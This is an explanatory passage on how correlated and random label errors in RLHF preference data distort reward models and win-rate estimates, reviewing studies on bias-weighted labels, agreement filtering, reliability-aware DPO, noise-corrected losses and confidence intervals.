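Label errors that all favour one response can change which response wins, even when a larger number of random errors would not. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the shorter of two responses. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, 56% of the labels still favour the shorter response, and it wins. If instead a fifth of the people who prefer the shorter response choose the longer one because it looks more thorough, only 12% of the labels are wrong, but the shorter response loses because it gets only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the labels.

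More labels make the second problem worse, just as more raters did when they all saw a wrong suggestion. A reward model trained on many such pairs can fit the labels well by rewarding length, and no one could tell from the labels that this is a mistake.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this kind of error with responses whose true score is a weighted sum of 20 features. A biased labeller adds a second set of weights to the true ones, which changes the direction of the weight vector, whereas random label flips do not. If the two sets have equal magnitude and are at right angles, the biased direction is 45 degrees from the true one, and the labeller prefers the wrong response in a quarter of pairs.

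*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce correlated label errors, because raters under the same conditions may lean the same way on the same prompts. It cites evidence from other kinds of machine learning that enlarging a dataset doesn't reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias. That evidence gives reason to expect the same problem with preference data, but it doesn't measure the problem there.

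#### Training on biased answers

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained models on deliberately biased labels, using questions that often lead people into known reasoning errors. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

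Each training pair contained the correct answer and the answer that the bias favours. Horter and colleagues set the share of labels that marked the biased answer as better, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Before this training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Labels for the biased answer : labels for the correct one | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after training with adjusted weights |
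|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 : 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 : 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer and the rest favoured biased answers, the trained model gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time. The reward model scored the biased answers higher, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards them.

The experiment doesn't show what a milder bias would do. In the last two rows, most labels were wrong, and an error rate above 50% reverses the winner whatever its cause. The researchers also generated the labels from ratios they chose rather than collecting them from raters.

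The last column shows the remedy that Horter and colleagues propose. An LLM judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the label then gets a weight:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the probability at which the weight falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If biased labels get a weight of 0.1 and correct ones 0.9, three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.3, less than that of a single correct one. Giving every label the same lower weight didn't help, which makes sense because it leaves the majority unchanged.

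How well this method works depends on the judge. Where the judge recognised a type of bias more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points, and where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. A judge that reliably picks the better answer could supply the label itself. The method is therefore most useful when people are better than the judge on most pairs but share a few errors that the judge can recognise.

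#### Finding and removing a bias

Developers can also look for individual labels that have made a reward model worse. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reversed labels in HH-RLHF to imitate raters who favour length or flattery, then estimated how much each training label affected the reward model's performance on a separate validation set. The method needs validation labels without the same bias. If the raters who made them also favoured length, the labels that taught the model to favour length would look helpful.

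Removing a bias can also remove real preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had preferred the longer response. Some of those raters may have wanted more detail.

### Training on contested pairs

If random errors are most common on close pairs, developers might do better to train only on pairs with high agreement. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early test of this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used summary comparisons that several people had judged, taken from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, to make four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one random sample.

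The reward model trained on data with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on a random test set, and the one trained on low-agreement data was the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
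|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

They conclude that training on pairs with a range of agreement works better than training only on pairs with the highest agreement, because reward models learn only superficial lessons from pairs with an obvious winner. The same pattern held when they used the reward models to train a summariser, although they judged its output by word overlap with reference summaries, a crude measure of quality.

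Gooding and Mansoor give convincing evidence that low agreement is harmful. In one of their examples, 11 people chose each summary, so any winner recorded for that pair is arbitrary. Their case for choosing pairs with a range of agreement levels over a random sample is weaker. They acknowledge that the two sets had similar levels of agreement, yet the sets' correlations with factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. A difference that large suggests that the results depend a good deal on which pairs each set contained.

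Newer evidence also supports keeping some pairs on which annotators disagree. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) compared unanimous pairs with lower-agreement pairs and found that the lower-agreement pairs could still guide training effectively, though it warns that factual tasks may need stricter standards. By contrast, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports filtering out ambiguous pairs, based on a simulation that replaced the preference rates of up to 80% of pairs with random values between 40% and 60%. By design, those pairs contained almost no useful information, whereas real people may split 60–40 for reasons that a model can learn.

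#### Giving contested pairs less weight

Developers can keep a contested pair but let it influence training less. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. They first used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate each rater's reliability and the true label of each pair, and dropped the pairs whose estimated label was a tie. They then multiplied the training penalty for each remaining pair by a weight:

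weight = ½(tanh(s / λ) + 1), where s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of votes for one response, with reliable raters counting for more, and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. The value of s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two pair 0.51. The weighting is fairly gentle, since a unanimous pair counts only 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two pair.

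The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref. The first column is a win rate on general requests, adjusted for response length, and the second is a win rate on harder requests.

| Method | General requests | Harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Drop pairs on which raters were least confident | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
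| Estimated labels and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, and the weights alone added little. Part of the reason may be that the method dropped more pairs, classifying 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. The gains also varied by model, and for Qwen2.5-7B the method lowered the win rate on harder requests from 78.2% to 77.1%.

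Huang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its raters. They treated all the first annotations as one rater's, all the second annotations as another's, and so on, so the differences in reliability between these constructed raters can't be differences between people. Some of them may reflect HelpSteer2's procedure, which called in extra raters only for disputed responses.

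Together, these studies support dropping pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split, or keeping them as soft labels, but not discarding every pair with any disagreement.

### Correcting the loss for flips

A noise-corrected loss builds an assumed error rate into training. The ordinary penalty for a label is −ln σ(gap), where the gap is the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the loser. The corrected penalty uses the flip formula:

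penalty = −ln[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap)]

If 74% of labels favour A and the developer sets ε to 0.2, the total penalty is lowest when σ(gap) is 0.9. The reward model then recovers the original gap of 2.20.

The correction depends on a good estimate of ε. If the developer assumes 10% flips, the recovered preference rate is (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%. Assuming 25% flips gives 98% and a gap of 3.89, almost twice the true one. The developer can't tell which estimate is right from the labels alone, because a 74% majority could come from a clear preference with many errors or a weaker preference with none.

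*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 raters during training instead of choosing one error rate for everyone. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. These gains suggest that raters differ enough in reliability for the estimates to be useful, but they don't show that the method found the true labels.

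A correction for random flips can make a shared bias worse. In the earlier example of a machine suggestion, 60% of unaided raters preferred A, but only 24% chose it after a program recommended B to everyone. A developer who sees the 24% and assumes that 20% of labels were flipped at random would estimate that (0.24 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 7%, of raters prefer A. The corrected model is then more confident in the wrong answer than an uncorrected one. Like the Dawid-Skene method, the correction also treats real differences in taste as mistakes.

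Errors also tend to be more common on some pairs than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50%, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. To account for this variation, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a version of DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip* in which the chance of a flipped label varies from pair to pair. This is more realistic, but it relies even more on the data to distinguish close preferences from errors.

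Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of errors that depend on what the rater sees. A program compared clips of simulated robots and gave wrong labels 10–40% of the time. In one version, it made more errors when two clips looked alike. In some settings, these errors badly hurt a leading method designed to filter out random flips. Methods with no filter did better in most settings. The tasks involved walking and manipulating objects, not text, but the results show that a correction can do harm when errors don't arise in the way it was designed to handle.

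Developers can also keep the labels as they are and rely less on any one reward model. Yan and colleagues combine the score from a main reward model with the lowest score from a set of alternatives, so that the language model gains less from responses that only one reward model scores highly. This guards against errors that differ between reward models, but if all of them learned from raters who favour length, even the lowest score will include a bonus for length.

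### What unstable labels do to a win rate

Developers also use preference labels to compare finished models, usually by reporting a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. Suppose that a new model wins 55% of 500 comparisons with an old one. The standard error is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 50.6% to 59.4%. The new model is probably better, but its true advantage could be tiny.

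Random label flips pull a win rate towards 50%. If the true rate is 55% and 20% of labels are reversed, the expected result is 53%, and with 500 comparisons the confidence interval around that result includes 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about 780 comparisons with correct labels and 2,200 with the flips. The extra comparisons cost money, but random flips don't favour either model.

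The calculation assumes independent comparisons. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 people judge each of 400 pairs of answers, and its intervals count the majority vote on each pair as one observation. The pair is the right unit for estimating how a model would do on new questions. For the 134 pairs in one of its comparisons, a 55% win rate has a margin of error of 8.4 points. Treating all 13,400 judgments as independent would shrink that margin to 0.8 points without adding any questions.

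#### A bias that the interval leaves out

Suppose that two models are equally good, but one writes longer responses, and raters' preference for length raises its win rate to 55%. The confidence interval describes how much this result would vary if the developer repeated the test with similar raters, prompts and responses. Those raters would also prefer longer responses, so the interval is centred around 55% instead of the correct value of 50%.

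With 500 comparisons, the 95% interval would contain 50% about 39% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, it would do so less than 1% of the time, so the developer would report a more precise result but be more likely to reach the wrong conclusion.

Shared suggestions have the same effect. GPT-4's measured performance rose after annotators saw its labels, and parsers scored higher on gold standards made from their own output. LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* warns that having people verify an LLM judge's labels introduces bias into a benchmark, and uses votes from real users instead. Those votes aren't influenced by the judge but still reflect the voters' own habits, including any preference for bold text or varied vocabulary.

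To estimate a shared bias, a developer needs a controlled comparison, such as the unaided control group described earlier. Statistical adjustment is cheaper, but the conclusion may depend on the adjustment. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a trained version of Llama-3-8B won 25.6% of comparisons, while the model before training won 31.6%. After adjustment for length, the trained version won 40.3% and the original 30.3%. Training therefore made the model worse by the raw win rates and better by the adjusted ones. Choosing between these results requires deciding whether length should count in a response's favour, and a confidence interval around either figure doesn't help with that decision.
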